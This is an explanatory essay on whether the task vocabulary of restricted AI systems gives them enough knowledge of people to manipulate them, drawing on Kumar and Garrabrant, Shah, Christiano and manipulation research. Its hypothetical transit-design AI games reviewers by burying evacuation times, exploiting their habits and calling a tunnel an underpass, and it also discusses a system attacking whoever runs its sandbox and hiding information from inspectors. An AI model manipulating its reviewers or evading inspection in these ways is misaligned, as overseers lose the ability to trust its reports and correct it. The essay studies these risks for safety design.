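# General human concepts in a task language and models of particular people: which one makes manipulation possible?

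## Restricted systems, task languages and two kinds of knowledge about people

A restricted system is an artificial intelligence that its designers confine to a single technical domain, such as physics or protein structure, and keep from learning about people. The idea comes from AI safety research, and its appeal is that a system that cannot predict people should have little ability to manipulate them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a pure case called STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a system would lack a human model, which is any internal representation that lets a system predict what people want, believe, approve of or do. *Thoughts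 on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives another reason for this restriction, which is that people can trust a good-looking result more if the system that produced it never learned what looks good to them.

The task language is the language people use to write the system's tasks and conditions for success. Its terms make up the task vocabulary. The language may be ordinary English or a formal notation that a computer can check.

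Kumar and Garrabrant's example is an AI that designs the mass transit system of a new city. Suppose the specification requires a seat for every passenger on a long trip, step-free access at every station, a tolerable wait for everyone, and a safe network. Before a program can test a design against these requirements, engineers have to turn each of them into something measurable. A seat becomes a surface of a certain width at a certain height, a tolerable wait becomes a number of minutes, and "safe" becomes a ceiling on the yearly probability of injury. The system may have been given no text about psychology, but those numbers come from human bodies, patience and attitudes to risk. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify a design task without modelling people at all when people will use the result.

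Researchers are building languages of this sort. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build a language for mathematical models of the world and for the safety specifications that an AI must provably meet. Teams of humans have to audit the models, so both people and proof-checking software must be able to read the language. Under Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancels its machine-learning arm, moves the arm's £18m into the language and tools, and focuses first on cybersecurity. The plan lists transport routing as a possible application. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several teams still working on the languages, including one developing a general theory of specification languages.

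So a restricted system with a useful job will know something about people, and there are two opposing views on whether that matters. One is that the task vocabulary is already a dangerous human model, because a system that can work out from "tolerable wait" how patient people are has begun to learn how to handle them. The other is that this knowledge is about as harmless as a chair maker's table of leg lengths. On that view, the danger begins only at run time, when the finished system is in use and starts to model its particular users and overseers (anyone who instructs, checks, scores or can stop it).

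### Scope and time

These answers differ in both scope and timing. Scope is whether the knowledge concerns people in general, a class of people such as reviewers, or one person. Timing is whether the knowledge existed before the system went into use or formed afterwards. A general human model describes people as a population, while an individual model describes an identified user or overseer. Either can exist before run time or arise during it, as the transit system shows.

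| Whom the knowledge is about | Fixed at design or training | Built at run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in general | The specification sets a seat width and a maximum wait of eight minutes. | Pooled ticket-gate counts change the system's estimate of how long riders will wait. |
| A class, such as reviewers | Scoring during training taught the system that reviewers pass designs with a confident safety summary. | Several rejections in the current tender lead the system to expect that the panel will refuse tunnels. |
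| One person | The training texts included the chief engineer's published reviews. | From her questions, the system infers that the chief engineer checks costs and skips evacuation times. |

The debate is mostly about the top left and bottom right cells, and there is an old engineering reason for pairing them. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, distinguished programs that hold one model of a "canonical", or typical, user from programs that model each user separately. She observed that programmers can build the canonical model into a program permanently, whereas the program has to build individual models as it runs. Even a chess program has a canonical model, since its search assumes an opponent who wants to win and will always find the best move.

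Rich's own program, Grundy, which recommended novels, shows how a model of a particular person can grow out of a general one. When a new user typed in the name John, Grundy activated two stored profiles, ANY-PERSON and MAN. It then asked him to describe himself in a few words, some of which triggered further profiles. ANY-PERSON predicted middling values for nearly every trait, with very low confidence ratings so that anything more specific could replace them at once. John's individual model therefore began as a general human model, which Grundy overwrote as evidence came in. ANY-PERSON seems harmless by itself, but a general model like it gives a system a starting point for modeling a particular person, and anyone who wants to forbid only individual models has to take that into account.

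General knowledge can also be much more powerful than knowing a seat width. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, a summary of the thinking behind Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple plans for a world model that stays largely agnostic about human behaviour. In the discussion underneath, he describes how someone could misuse the scheme by replacing that provision with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. Such a model would describe nobody in particular, and its makers could finish it before the system ever ran, so it would belong in the same cell of the table as the eight-minute wait. How dangerous a piece of knowledge is therefore depends on what it is about, such as how people sit or how they react to an argument, as well as on scope and time.

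Knowledge about reviewers as a class that the system picked up in training, in the middle of the left-hand column, is the awkward case. Nobody wrote it into the specification, so a careful reading of the task vocabulary would not find it. A ban on models of individuals would not exclude it either, because it concerns no identified person. The system learns it from the scores. Suppose the developers train the transit system on thousands of draft designs, each marked by a hired engineer. If the engineers tend to give higher marks to drafts with a confident safety summary, training will reinforce confident summaries whether or not the designs deserve them. This is a form of leakage, in which information about people reaches the system through its tasks, data or feedback although nobody meant to supply it.

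In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss the observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. They suggest that authoritative wording may have fooled the people who rated the answers during training. If this conjecture is right, the models have already learned a weakness of raters in general without a model of any one rater.

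### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions by four elements (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with all of them.

An incentive exists, roughly, when influencing a person would raise the reward that the system receives in training. Causal influence diagrams make this exact. They are graphs with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant features of its environment, and the quantity it is trained to maximise. A system has an incentive to control some feature X if a path runs from its decisions through X to its reward. In the transit case, let X be the reviewer's opinion of the design. If the reward is the reviewer's mark, the path runs from the design document through her opinion to the mark, and the incentive exists. If the reward is a simulator's count of minutes travelled, no path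 passes through her opinion. An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, since a system may have too little data or ability to act on it. It is also not strictly necessary, since a randomly initialised system could, with very small probability, behave as manipulatively as you like.

Requiring intent is meant to separate accidents from policy. Without that requirement, a covert and harmful act that a system stumbled on once while exploring would count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test they review counts an action as intended if the system took it, had alternatives, and could expect none of them to do better according to its own world model and goals. This test is difficult to apply to a language model because its world model is implicit and hard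 to extract.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But it is unclear whether the person has to be unaware that a system is operating at all, how its developers trained it, or how it reaches its decisions. To say that a system harmed someone, you also need a view of how that person would have changed without it and of which changes are bad, and people disagree about both. For example, switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and many would call the result good.

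Other recent definitions rely mainly on one or two of these elements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements and treats covertness as common but not essential. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as circumventing a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They hold that this always harms the person's decision process but may not harm the outcome. The law can be narrower. They note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits such techniques only where significant harm results or is likely.

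From here on, manipulation means influencing a person covertly or by exploiting their weaknesses, and not by giving good reasons. This is close to the DeepMind definition. It leaves out harm, because including it would raise a dispute about values every time, and intent, because nobody can yet measure it. Incentive is treated as a cause of manipulation rather than part of the definition. The boundary is still unclear in some cases, such as the graphic pictures of the effects of smoking that Carroll and colleagues mention, which persuade without adding any information but which not everyone would call manipulative.

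This definition does not require a manipulator to know whom it is dealing with. A transit proposal that buries its evacuation times on page 400 exploits the fatigue of any reader. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which gives a taxonomy of manipulation in conversations with AI, treats tailoring to an individual as making manipulation especially troubling, but allows that an act can count as manipulation without every feature on its list. Whether manipulation requires models of particular people is therefore an empirical question.

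### Knowledge, incentive and channel

To manipulate people by more than luck, a system needs knowledge of what will move them, an incentive to manipulate them, and a channel, meaning an output that reaches a person and can affect what that person thinks or does. The incentive may come from training or from an operator who instructs the system to pursue a covert goal.

The task vocabulary affects only what the system knows. The transit system could understand human impatience very well and still be harmless if only a simulator scores its designs and its output is a file of track coordinates that a program checks. If it instead had to maximise a reviewer's mark and could write the covering report, a much cruder understanding of people might be enough to make it harmful.

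Designers can therefore work on any of the three conditions. A restricted system limits what the AI knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) does nearly the opposite. It divides agency along similar lines, into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence. This system would even reason about the fact that people lie, but it would have no goals of its own and could output only its best estimate of a probability. Dalrymple's scheme addresses all three conditions. It keeps the world model vague about human behaviour, has people audit formal specifications instead of rating plans so that the system does not optimise for human approval, and limits how complex a plan may be when it leaves the box.

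The conditions are not independent. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system whose outputs hardly affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, so narrowing the channel can also weaken the incentive. Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee that manipulation will succeed. In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

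A channel can also carry information back to the system. The system learns nothing about the chief engineer from the exchange if she only receives a finished plan. But her job is to reply with questions and objections, and these give the system material for a model of her as an individual. The city could prevent this by having her send only a pass or fail, or by wiping the system's memory between reviews. Neither measure would remove what the system had already learned in training about reviewers in general.

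## Arguments for excluding all human information, or only models of individuals

The case for excluding information about people from a system starts with how people check its work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it. A planner uses such a procedure when she approves a transit design because it looks good after an afternoon's reading. A system that can predict her approval could learn to win it without giving the city a good transit system.

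Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who run the system on invented data for one city and then for a much stranger one. Each time it returns sensible designs with metrics and supporting arguments. Whether the developers should trust it with the real city depends partly on how much it knows about them. As a made-up example, suppose half the designs it could produce are good, and reviewers pass every good design and one bad design in ten. About 91% of the designs that pass are good. If the system has learned what reviewers look for, and eight in ten of its bad designs get through, only 56% of the designs that pass are good, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Passing review is therefore weaker evidence that a design is good when the system knows its reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

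Keeping the system ignorant does not fully remove the problem. If the developers repeatedly reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they may select for designs whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is much weaker than that in a system that models approval, because it acts only during audits, whereas such a system can aim for approval every time it searches for a design.

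An audit can never be wholly independent of the system it checks, though. If reviewers check whether a design suits people, a system that regularly passes must contain some information about what suits people. The risk depends on the kind of information the system shares with the reviewers. Knowing how wide a seat should be helps it produce good designs, while knowing that reviewers skim appendices mostly helps it get bad ones approved. By this standard, most of a task vocabulary is safe to include. The exception is a term that is also the audit's only test. If "safe" means a simulated evacuation in under six minutes, and the reviewer checks nothing else, the system can meet the limit with a station that is dangerous in other ways. That would be a flaw in the specification, however, and the system could produce such a design without knowing anything about the reviewer.

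### Closeness to manipulation

Developers can also implement the right design incorrectly, so they would like every system that resembles the intended one to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling fails this test because it is "very close to human manipulation in design space", the space of possible systems arranged by similarity. A system that predicts which arguments will convince a reviewer already has most of what it needs to choose arguments that will convince them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that if a bug leaves a system pursuing the wrong objective without limit, an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, is better than one connected to human preferences.

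While OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The change also reversed a penalty meant to keep the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently but was trained to get low ratings. OpenAI had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Nobody was manipulated, but the incident supports the narrower point that information about what people dislike can make an error worse. A ban on models of individuals would not have helped, because the raters all followed the same instructions.

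How close modelling people is to manipulating them depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a police analyst fits a simple statistical formula to old crime records to predict which cases detectives will solve. The formula is a human model in a loose sense, because it predicts what detectives and criminals will do. But a small bug could not make it plan perfect crimes, because it cannot plan anything. A list of seat widths is even further from manipulation. The argument from design space therefore applies mainly to systems that can already plan and whose human models cover how people form judgements.

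Garrabrant, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later gave a different reason. He discussed human models in a recorded conversation in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, who took the more sceptical side. Garrabrant still thought that a system that models humans might slip into manipulation, but his main concern had become whether an inspector looking inside the system could tell modelling from manipulation. He thought that twenty years of serious work might let people distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one modelling her for a legitimate purpose.

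The transit system shows why this would be hard. Suppose it has learned that the chief engineer skips evacuation times. It could use that fact to put them on the first page or to hide them on page 400. An inspector who found the fact inside the system would not know which it would do. Garrabrant would forbid all thinking about people, including the harmless kind, because that boundary is easier to police. Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic. He mentioned training against deliberately difficult cases, searching the network for concepts connected with deception, and testing what the system would have done in other circumstances.

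Allowing general human concepts would make Garrabrant's boundary less clear. If the system may reason about a tolerable wait, an inspector can no longer treat every thought about people as a warning sign, and must decide whether a particular thought about impatience is for scheduling trains or for influencing reviewers. Engineers could restore some clarity by translating the vocabulary before the system sees it, giving it a limit of 480 seconds instead of the word "tolerable". The limit still reflects something about human patience, but the system can use it without reasoning about patience.

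A ban on human information is meant to prevent particular hazards, such as manipulation of the operators, so "human-independent" should not be defined so strictly that perhaps only fundamental physics qualifies. Nearly all engineering concepts divide the world in ways that suit human purposes, and a ban that excluded them would leave almost nothing to work with. A useful system may also need some human information, so developers who remove as much of the explicit kind as possible could end up with a system that models people implicitly, in ways that are harder to find. An openly listed vocabulary at least gives an inspector something to compare the system against.

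### An approved class of crude models

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that carries out limited tasks and models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well. The entry does not discuss task vocabulary, but seat widths and average waiting times would presumably fit within the approved class because they describe people about as crudely as possible.

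This differs from a ban on individual models. The entry allows that programmers might be a special case, where the system could have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions as long as the model is not good enough to manipulate them psychologically. So Yudkowsky's scheme could permit a limited model of identified overseers while excluding a general human model that was too detailed. It would forbid the theory Dalrymple imagined of how nervous systems respond to language, even though that theory describes nobody in particular. A reader of Garrabrant and Shah's conversation proposed a similar limit on detail, under which a system could do physical tasks of any complexity but model human social thinking only up to the level of a five-year-old.

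Enforcing such a limit would be difficult. The AI would need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human or something humans partly affect. For a transit system, that includes traffic, land prices and the number of people on a platform. The AI would then have to send each attempt to an approved model, even if it rewrote its own code. Arbital also considers an AI that uses only known algorithms and cannot improve itself, with human monitors approving each new subject it reasons about. That would take a lot of vigilance, and the entry notes that the monitors would struggle if the AI tried to open a new domain of human modelling every second.

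Two objections appear below the entry. The first objector would be shocked if people gave up so much ability for safety, and thinks this would happen only if every other reasonable approach failed and there was either very good coordination or a well-coordinated group that took over the world. The second objection is that the restriction does not make the problem much easier. If a system is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble some other way.

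The second objection is strong against anyone who expects a badly designed system to be safe because it is ignorant of people. It is weaker against Garrabrant, who wants the restriction because it makes the system easier to inspect. A defender could also say that safety is a matter of degree. The first developers of a very powerful system will have little time and no experience with such systems, and a method of control that is too weak to cover every subject might be good enough for a few.

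### How much a useful system has to know

Shah would rate how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat this as a yes-or-no question. He thinks a system's position on the scale depends mainly on what people want it to do, with physics near the bottom and sales and marketing near the top. His example of scientific work without human modelling is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He would encourage developers to use AI for physics and engineering more than for selling things, but he did not think research on systems without human models was a good use of resources.

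Garrabrant persuaded Shah that the training method also matters. In iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people working with AI helpers train a system, which then helps them train the next one. As Garrabrant and Shah understood it, people in such a scheme judge both the system's answer and how it reached that answer. Both found it plausible, without being sure, that every standard for judging reasoning reflects human peculiarities. If so, this feedback would give the system a great deal of information about the people providing it. Shah guessed, making up the number, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, and that it would add something like 1% in a marketing system.

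If that is even roughly right, anyone worried about the word "seat" in a specification should worry more about reviewers' comments on the system's reasoning. The vocabulary is fixed and anyone can read it, whereas the comments keep arriving and reveal what reviewers notice. But a system that gets no such guidance has to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and it may do so in an alien way that people struggle to check. Garrabrant thought the two risks were so different that researchers should look into both.

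Garrabrant also suggested a way to keep the human facts separate. He thought the amplification scheme should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people in it. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson objected that the scheme gets its understanding of English from the people, and that aliens would not understand English. Garrabrant replied that this should not matter for a physics problem, and that for a social problem the aliens could break the task into parts and ask humans only for social facts. The objection matters for task languages because a specification in ordinary English requires the system to know a language that people made for all their purposes, while a formal notation can leave out most of that human information.

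Shah argues more generally that a system always needs some information about human preferences to do something people like. This information can be measured in bits, each of which halves the set of possibilities. If a system could produce 1,024 station layouts and people would accept only one, picking it out would take ten bits. Most real tasks have vastly more possible outcomes, and a general preference for plans with little impact supplies relatively few of the bits needed. The most useful systems would then be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. Shah infers that such systems will understand people very well, so avoiding human models means giving up a lot of performance.

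The inference is weaker for narrow tasks. Ten thousand bits about platform heights, gradients and door widths would rule out nearly all bad station designs, but a system that had them still could not predict how a reviewer responds to flattery. The inference is much stronger for open-ended tasks, because the people who write the specification cannot list everything they care about.

The Alignment Forum wiki entry *value laden* defines a value-laden concept as one that an agent could not reliably apply without lots of complicated information about human goals and desires. Its example is the request to cure cancer without any important side effects, where what counts as important depends on what people care about. Engineers can replace "seat" with a few dimensions and lose little, but to specify "important side effect" they have to either list every effect that matters, and probably miss some,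 or give the system enough knowledge of people to judge for itself. A task vocabulary can therefore contain both harmless terms and terms that require a detailed human model.

Few parts of this debate deal with vocabulary directly. The wiki entry and Hobson's remark about English do, and so does a short passage by Kumar and Garrabrant. They write that even tasks that look unrelated to people carry slight traces of the human motives behind them. They say abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned the puzzles to represent human problems. They present this as a difficulty for their own proposal, but do not claim that such traces would be enough for manipulation. Yudkowsky's genie, Shah's scale and Garrabrant's argument about inspection concern human modelling in general, so applying them to a word like "seat" is a further step, which these writers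 did not take.

STEM AI is less useful because it works only on technical problems, but its supporters can point to the enormous benefits of solving some of them, such as protein folding or nanotechnology. However, it could not help researchers align other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. It might speed up the technology for building dangerous AI without helping anyone control it. Restricting it to technical problems also doesn't guarantee safety, since it could still create another model that thinks about something else.

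### Subtracting the known vocabulary

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the danger in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by observing another. Take a reviewer who passes half of all designs. Before she announces her verdict, there is one bit of uncertainty about it. If the system's output lets you predict the verdict with certainty, the output and the verdict share one bit. If your prediction is right nine times in ten whichever way she decides, they share about 0.53 bits, and if you can do no better than a coin toss they share none. In general,

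I(S; P) = U(P) − U(P | S)

where P stands for the facts about people, S for the state of the system, U(P) for the uncertainty about those facts, and U(P | S) for the uncertainty that remains once you have seen the system.

If human information is measured by mutual information, nearly everything contains some. People fall and collide like other bodies, so a system that models mechanics contains some information about them. In the 2021 discussion with Garrabrant and Shah, Hobson called mutual information too low a bar for that reason. He suggested counting only the information about humans that goes beyond physics and other background facts about the universe. Garrabrant said he had never intended mutual information as the test, only as a guide to the sort of thing an inspector might look for.

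Hobson did not mention task vocabularies, but his suggestion can be extended to them. Call the vocabulary V. If the facts about people, including the engineers who wrote it, completely determine the vocabulary, the total divides exactly into two parts:

I(S; P) = I(S; V) + I(S; P | V)

I(S; V) measures the information the system shares with the vocabulary, which anyone can read. I(S; P | V) measures the human information that came from somewhere else. The eight-minute limit on waiting belongs to the first term. If the system has learned from its scores that reviewers like confident safety summaries, that belongs to the second, and an inspector should look for it. Subtracting the vocabulary term would let a designer permit general human concepts and still strictly limit all other human information.

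The subtraction has a serious flaw, because mutual information ignores the effort of working something out. Suppose a system knows only the vocabulary but thinks about it for a very long time. It concludes from two hundred safety limits that people dread being trapped underground, and then works out how to exploit that. The vocabulary already implied everything it concluded, so the remainder I(S; P | V) is still zero. A measure that caught this would have to count conclusions as well as raw information. Garrabrant said that the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody has yet invented.

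Measuring the quantity is also difficult because it requires cases in which the facts about people differ, and there is only one human species. Developers cannot repeat the training process in worlds where humans are different and see what changes inside the system. Garrabrant mentioned a practical method that lenders could use to keep a credit-scoring system from using race. They would train a second program to guess an applicant's race from the last layer of the network, and penalise the scoring system whenever the guesses succeed. This works because applicants differ in race. Facts about humans in general are the same in every case, so a second program trained to guess them can learn the answer and ignore the first system. If the developers give the second program too little time or computing power to do that, the first system may be able to encode the information in a form that the second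 program cannot detect.

A ban on models of individuals is easier to check than a ban on all human information. Developers can run the same system with a thousand different reviewers and test whether its internal state distinguishes between them, though they would have to allow for differences caused by each reviewer's current request. They have no equivalent test for knowledge of humanity as a whole. This is a practical reason to prefer the narrower ban, even if general knowledge turns out to be dangerous too.

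### Leaks, secrecy and later learning

Any rule that separates general from individual knowledge has to account for systems that can infer information they weren't given. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considers a model trained to answer questions. It may learn to answer honestly or to predict what a human would say. Hiding information about humans might make prediction difficult enough that honesty is easier to learn.

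Christiano decided against relying on hiding information about humans from a model. It seemed inevitable to him that the environment would leak some, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A task language is one of those things, so this is close to a direct argument that vocabulary matters. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be fine but said it would make him quite uncomfortable. He also thought that training a model to answer people's questions may already give it enough information to infer how they picture the world, even if it has seen nothing else of them.

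His broader objection is to security through obscurity, a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know certain facts. Here the facts would have to stay hidden from a system that keeps getting more capable. Cryptographers prefer to assume that an attacker knows the method and to protect only a secret key, which they can change if it gets out. General facts about human nature make a poor secret because evidence of them is everywhere and nobody can change them. Facts about a particular overseer are easier to protect. The city can keep the reviewer anonymous and appoint a different one next month, which would make much of what the system had learned about her useless.

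Secrecy may be more useful for testing. An independent safety institute could build detailed models of human cognition, keep them private, and use them to simulate how people would respond to a new AI system. If developers had the same models, they could tune the system until it passed, whether or not it was safe with real people. This resembles the argument for independent audits, except that the institute withholds knowledge from the developers. The argument applies to models of attention, belief and persuasion, but hardly to ordinary terms in a task language.

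General knowledge also makes it easier to build an individual model, as it did for Rich's novel-recommending program. Suppose a transit system has learned that reviewers come in eight types, according to which parts of a design they check. It could then need only three yes-or-no clues to identify the chief engineer's type. Without the eight types, it would need far more evidence to learn which parts she checks, and she might never supply it. A ban that covers only individual models therefore leaves the system well prepared to build one. But this preparation comes from knowledge about reviewers, which a list of seat widths would not provide. It also doesn't follow that the finished model would add much to the system's influence; trials on people can measure how much it adds.

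Shah thought that restricting a system to science would lower the risk if it were somewhat smarter than humans, because a system that knows nothing about people is unlikely to succeed in turning against them. He was much more afraid of a restricted system that was vastly smarter. If it had goals, it would probably seek more resources, and so have a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn very quickly and then act. Garrabrant did not dispute this, and said he definitely did not want people to rely on such systems forever. He hoped such a system could do one important piece of technical work, such as inventing a way to scan brains, that would make a safer method possible.

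The contents of the original vocabulary would hardly matter for a system like that, because it could learn whatever its designers had left out if it had a reason to look and some contact with the world. Shah's scenario is therefore a problem for both broad exclusion and the narrower ban. It makes the system's incentives and channels more important, and researchers have run experiments on removing incentives. For a weaker system without such goals, what it learned at the start could still make a difference.

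A system might not need any concept of humans to attack them. Another participant in the 2021 discussion asked about an AI that reasons only about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It might work out that some agent is running its sandbox, and attack that agent without ever learning that the agent is human. Garrabrant found it scary for a system to think about agents in general, though less scary than for it to think about humans. He was unsure whether a very powerful system could avoid thinking about agents. Shah said that anyone who wants to exclude the kinds of reasoning a system could use against people should probably exclude reasoning about agency too.

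Removing every human term from the task language would not prevent this, but general knowledge of agents would mostly allow things other than manipulation. A system could learn from decision theory that agents respond to threats and offers, or that they act on incomplete information, but not that people get tired by page 400 or trust a confident tone, which are the kinds of weakness a manipulator exploits. Deception about facts is the exception, since false statements and omissions can mislead any agent, human or not, that relies on the system's reports.

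## What the words of a task language reveal about people

Engineers can give a restricted system the word "seat" in three ways, which reveal very different amounts about the people who will sit down.

A word in a task language may be only a symbol. A formal specification could require a seat for every passenger on a trip longer than twenty minutes and leave "seat" undefined. If the engineers replaced "seat" with "g17" throughout, a proof checker would accept the same proofs. The system would learn that each passenger on a long trip needs a g17, but not what a g17 is for.

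The engineers could instead define a seat as a level surface 45 cm wide and 43 cm above the floor, with a back, that can bear 150 kg. From that, a system that knows some mechanics could work out roughly how wide and heavy passengers are, and perhaps that they bend at the hip and knee, but not why anyone would rather sit than stand.

The system may also have learned the word from human writing, as language models do. People write about seats when they are tired, when somebody gives one up for a pregnant woman, when they pay extra for first class and when a politician loses an election. A system that has read enough of this has information about comfort, fatigue, courtesy and status.

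Which of these applies depends partly on the system that reads the specification. A language model trained on much of the web can apply what it has learned about seats even if the file contains only the word "seat". Replacing "seat" with "g17" would help a little, but if the file also gives each passenger one g17, 45 cm wide and with a back, the model could probably infer what it is. A system trained only on the specification and a physics simulator has no such knowledge. So it makes little sense to ask whether a task vocabulary is a human model without considering what else the system has read.

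To manipulate a reviewer, a system has to predict how she will respond to what it shows her. Words for objects, words that express a judgement and words for states of mind differ greatly in how much they help it make that prediction.

### Objects and their functions

Words like "seat", "handrail" and "ticket gate" seem to refer to people indirectly, through the purpose of the object, since a seat is for sitting on. In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon (2023) use formal logic to define a thing's function. They define a behaviour of a complex object as its function if some possible agent would have it as a goal. A part's function is whatever it contributes to the behaviour of the whole, so a car's steering wheel is for making the car go in particular directions.

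The person in this definition is only a placeholder. The agent can be hypothetical, and Hobbs and Gordon also apply the definition to trees, whose "goal" is to grow and reproduce, and to volcanoes, whose "goal" is to erupt. A system could use it to work out which parts of a ticket gate matter without knowing what annoys passengers about them.

A system that learned its words from text has learned more than this, and researchers have measured how closely its concepts resemble people's. One method is to present three items and ask which is the odd one out. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 judgements of similarity among three items from each of 77 language models, and compared the resulting maps of concepts with one made from people's choices. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic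 representations* (2026), 20 people and five language models rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity, and five models are few to base a trend on. The improvement also varied across the dimensions.

If a model and a person both pick the hammer as the odd one out among a hammer, a chair and a bench, they sort furniture in the same way. Sorting things as people do would help a system label a station map so that people can find things. It would hardly help the system predict whether a reviewer will approve an expensive bench, so object words are of little use for manipulation, even when a system has learned them from text.

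### Words that express a judgement

"Safe", "comfortable" and "readable" describe how people respond to things. An engineer can define "safe" as fewer than one serious injury in ten million trips, which gives the system the level of risk the city will accept. The definition leaves out what people fear, and they often rank dangers differently from the injury statistics.

Text contains a good deal of information about how people judge things. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared people's ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as bad to good, with the positions of the same words inside language models. The human ratings mostly reduced to three dimensions, which psychologists call evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation also came first in the models, and bad to good was its strongest scale in every model. The match was weaker after that. People's second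 dimension was potency, while the models' was more like vibrancy, running from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) used 360 words to look for such structure deeper inside the models. The structure appeared clearly about 30% of the way through a small model and halfway through a large one.

Much simpler systems pick up judgements too. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. Words with similar lists are close together, and researchers measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the lists. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used an embedding called GloVe, which other researchers had built from 840 billion words and word-like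 units of web text. They scored each word *w* as follows:

score(*w*) = average closeness to pleasant words − average closeness to unpleasant words

The pleasant words included "caress" and "sunrise", and the unpleasant ones "filth" and "vomit". Flowers scored higher than insects by 1.50 standard deviations, on a measure that cannot exceed 2. A similar score, using female and male words instead, had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in 50 American occupations. The embedding therefore contained both an attitude toward flowers and insects and a social fact about who does which jobs, although nobody had deliberately put either into it.

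Caliskan-Islam and colleagues come closer to predicting what people do in their work on names. In an earlier field experiment, economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview than those with African American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that the European American names were also closer to pleasant words. This matches the direction of the experiment's result, but they had to assume that closeness to pleasant words stands for an interview invitation, and the distances give no basis for expecting a difference of 50% rather than 5%. They also cite a laboratory study in which people's scores on a test of implicit bias did not predict how well they cooperated, so a real association can still be a poor guide to what someone will do.

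The word "safe" itself has had a more direct test. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, drew a line through an embedding from words like "safe" to words like "dangerous" and read off where other words fell along it. In symbols, the danger score of a word **w** is

**w** · (**dangerous** − **safe**)

where the bold letters stand for lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them item by item and adding up the results. They ran 52 such tests, on animals by size, for example, and compared each with the ratings of about 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47. The best result was 0.94, for first names by gender, and the worst was −0.15, for cities by cost. People agreed with one another much more closely than that, so disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall. Danger was one of the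 features that the method recovered in every category where they tried it.

The transit system could use that knowledge. Suppose it has learned from text that "tunnel" is more closely associated with "dangerous" than "underpass" is. It could predict that reviewers will be slightly warier of a tunnel, and call the tunnel an underpass in its report. This small manipulation would require the learned sense of the words and a report that somebody reads, but no model of any particular reviewer. A system with only the injury limit would have no reason to prefer either name.

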